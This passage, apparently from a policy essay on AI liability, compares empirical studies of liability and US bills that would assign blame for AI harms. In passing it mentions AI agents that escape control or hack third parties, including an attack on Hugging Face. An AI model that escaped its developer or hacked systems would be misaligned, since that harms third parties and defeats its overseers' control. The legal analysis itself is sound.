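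*Defensive Medicine* (2019), by Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber, found less benefit from liability. American soldiers treated in military hospitals cannot sue for negligence, but their families can, and so can soldiers treated in civilian hospitals. When some military hospitals closed, patients had to go elsewhere for reasons unrelated to their health, which made the comparison fairer. Immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients, so some of the care doctors provide for fear of lawsuits apparently does not help patients.

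Both studies can be right because they cover different hospitals and measure different outcomes. They suggest that liability improves safety somewhat and wastes some money. Developers may respond more strongly to liability than doctors, whose insurers pay most claims and often charge careful and careless doctors similar premiums.

Removing a manufacturer's liability can make a product's users more careful. In 1994 Congress ended most claims against the makers of small aircraft more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), estimated that a plane's chance of an accident fell by about 14% when its maker's liability ended. Owners flew less at night, filed more flight plans and retired older planes. This is a reason to keep doctors liable for notes they approve carelessly, but it is little evidence of how liability affects a developer.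 A developer can update a model already in use, whereas the aircraft makers could hardly redesign planes they had sold 18 years before.

Nuclear power resembles frontier AI more closely, but the evidence is weaker because all American reactors are under the same liability scheme. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and its ratings came to affect their insurance premiums. Safety improved, but the government tightened its rules in the same years, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from insurance.

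### What AI companies did after being sued

Character.AI announced new protections for minors in October 2024, on the day Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's suicide became public. A year later it said it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after Adam Raine's parents sued.

These changes fit the argument in Lawfare that costly judgments or settlements can push developers towards safer practice. The companies acted before any court had found them liable, so the threat of a verdict may have been enough. But the effect of the lawsuits cannot be separated from that of other events at the time. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, began an inquiry into chatbots and children. California passed a law on companion chatbots the following month, and senators introduced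 a bill to ban such chatbots for minors the day before Character.AI announced its restriction. Engineers must also have started work on the first protections before they were announced. Proving that a new feature reduced the number of children harmed would require data on what happened to users before and after it.

### The proposals in Congress

Experts cited in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) say existing American law may not cover runaway agents at all. For instance, the main federal hacking law applies to people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and a company whose agents escape by accident has no such intent. Eastland adds that few precedents settle how an agent's developer and user should share the blame.

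| Proposal | Who would be liable or protected | For what |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Developers liable | Unintended actions by their models against third parties |
| CLAIM Act (House draft, October 2026) | Developers easier to sue | Harm that their agents cause to third parties |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and operators liable, in civil and criminal law | Hacking by AI agents |
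| AI LEAD Act | Developers liable | Defective design and failure to warn, among other grounds |
| Trump America AI Act (discussion draft) | Developers and deployers liable | Breach of a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm |
| Lummis bill | Developers protected | Harm when licensed professionals use their products |

The SAFE AI Act's liability regime, which Hashim and colleagues call ambitious, would help most with incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. If it applies no matter how careful the developer was, it imposes strict liability for the harm that courts are least able to judge. A patient whose medical note contains a wrong word is also a third party, but a developer could argue that the error is not an action against her. The word "unintended" may also exclude cases where an agent hacks a company on its user's instructions, because the user intended the hack.

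Representative Lori Trahan's draft, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, has a similar aim. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes it as a way to clarify developers' liability for their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue. Trahan also sponsors the revised FRONTIER Act, so she evidently sees lawsuits as an addition to evaluations and emergency powers, not a replacement.

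A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would go further for hacking. It would make both the developers and operators of agents criminally liable as well as open to lawsuits, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Criminal penalties could partly make up for a developer's inability to pay, because the company's bankruptcy wouldn't keep an executive out of prison. They could also punish people for an escape that nobody knew how to prevent, so the bill needs to specify what a person must have known or ignored to be guilty. Hawley's call for new regulation puts him at odds with the White House and much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

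Two other proposals rely on more familiar ideas. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with the Democrat Dick Durbin, would write product liability for AI into federal law. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, anyone who substantially modifies a product counts as a developer, which could include a scribe company that fine-tunes a general model. The Trump America AI Act is closer to negligence. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that its duty of care covers foreseeable harm, so its effect on frontier developers would depend on what judges thought they should have foreseen.

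The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model law for states that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. According to the institute's one-page summary, developers also could not use contracts to make others reimburse them, as their terms of service often try to do. Strict liability is the right rule when courts can't judge whether a developer did enough to prevent the harm, but catastrophes are the harm that developers are least able to pay for, so the law would need large compulsory insurance or safety rules alongside it to have its full effect.

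Some lawmakers want to reduce developers' liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's bill would protect a developer when a licensed professional uses its product, if the developer publishes a description of the model and its key design specifications, according to PYMNTS. A doctor using an AI scribe, for example, would have more reason to check each note, but the developer, which could fix a fault across all notes, would have less reason to do so.

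The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* concerned far larger harms: at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It proposed to protect a developer from liability if it had published the required safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that was only negligent would have owed nothing, so the precaution in the earlier example would have saved a developer no money unless omitting it was reckless. OpenAI supported the bill, but the Institute for Security and Technology thinks that liability for severe harm, with no blanket protection, would give a developer's other obligations consequences.

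### Would strict liability stop useful models?

The main objection to strict liability is that it would discourage innovation. LawAI replies that the rule only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so a model whose benefits exceed its harm should still be worth releasing.

That reply assumes that developers can charge for most of the benefits. Suppose a university publishes a model's weights for free. Users gain $1 billion from the model, and it causes $50 million of harm. Society is $950 million better off, but under strict liability the university would owe $50 million and earn nothing, so it would probably not publish. A company that sells access can raise its prices to cover the expected harm, although it too may give up projects whose benefits go mostly to other people.

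Liability can drive suppliers out of a market, as it did with medical implants. Around 1990 the maker of a faulty jaw implant went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied one of the materials. DuPont won most of the cases, but it and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patents for such implants then fell by about 36% compared with other medical technology. An AI developer might likewise refuse to supply medical companies if it earned a few cents from each note an AI scribe wrote but had to pay for every injured patient.

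Lawmakers could avoid much of this by limiting strict liability to catastrophes and to agents that attack third parties, while judging ordinary errors by negligence or the existing law on defective products. Developers of small open models that can do neither kind of harm would then have little to fear. The Future of Life Institute (2023) wanted EU liability law to cover open-source systems even when nobody sells them. It has a good case for the most capable models, because nobody can recall published weights or stop people from removing the safeguards, so the expected harm may be greater than from a model the developer keeps on its own computers. If strict liability led the developer to keep those weights private, the public would lose some useful research, but the developer could withdraw the model after the first accident.
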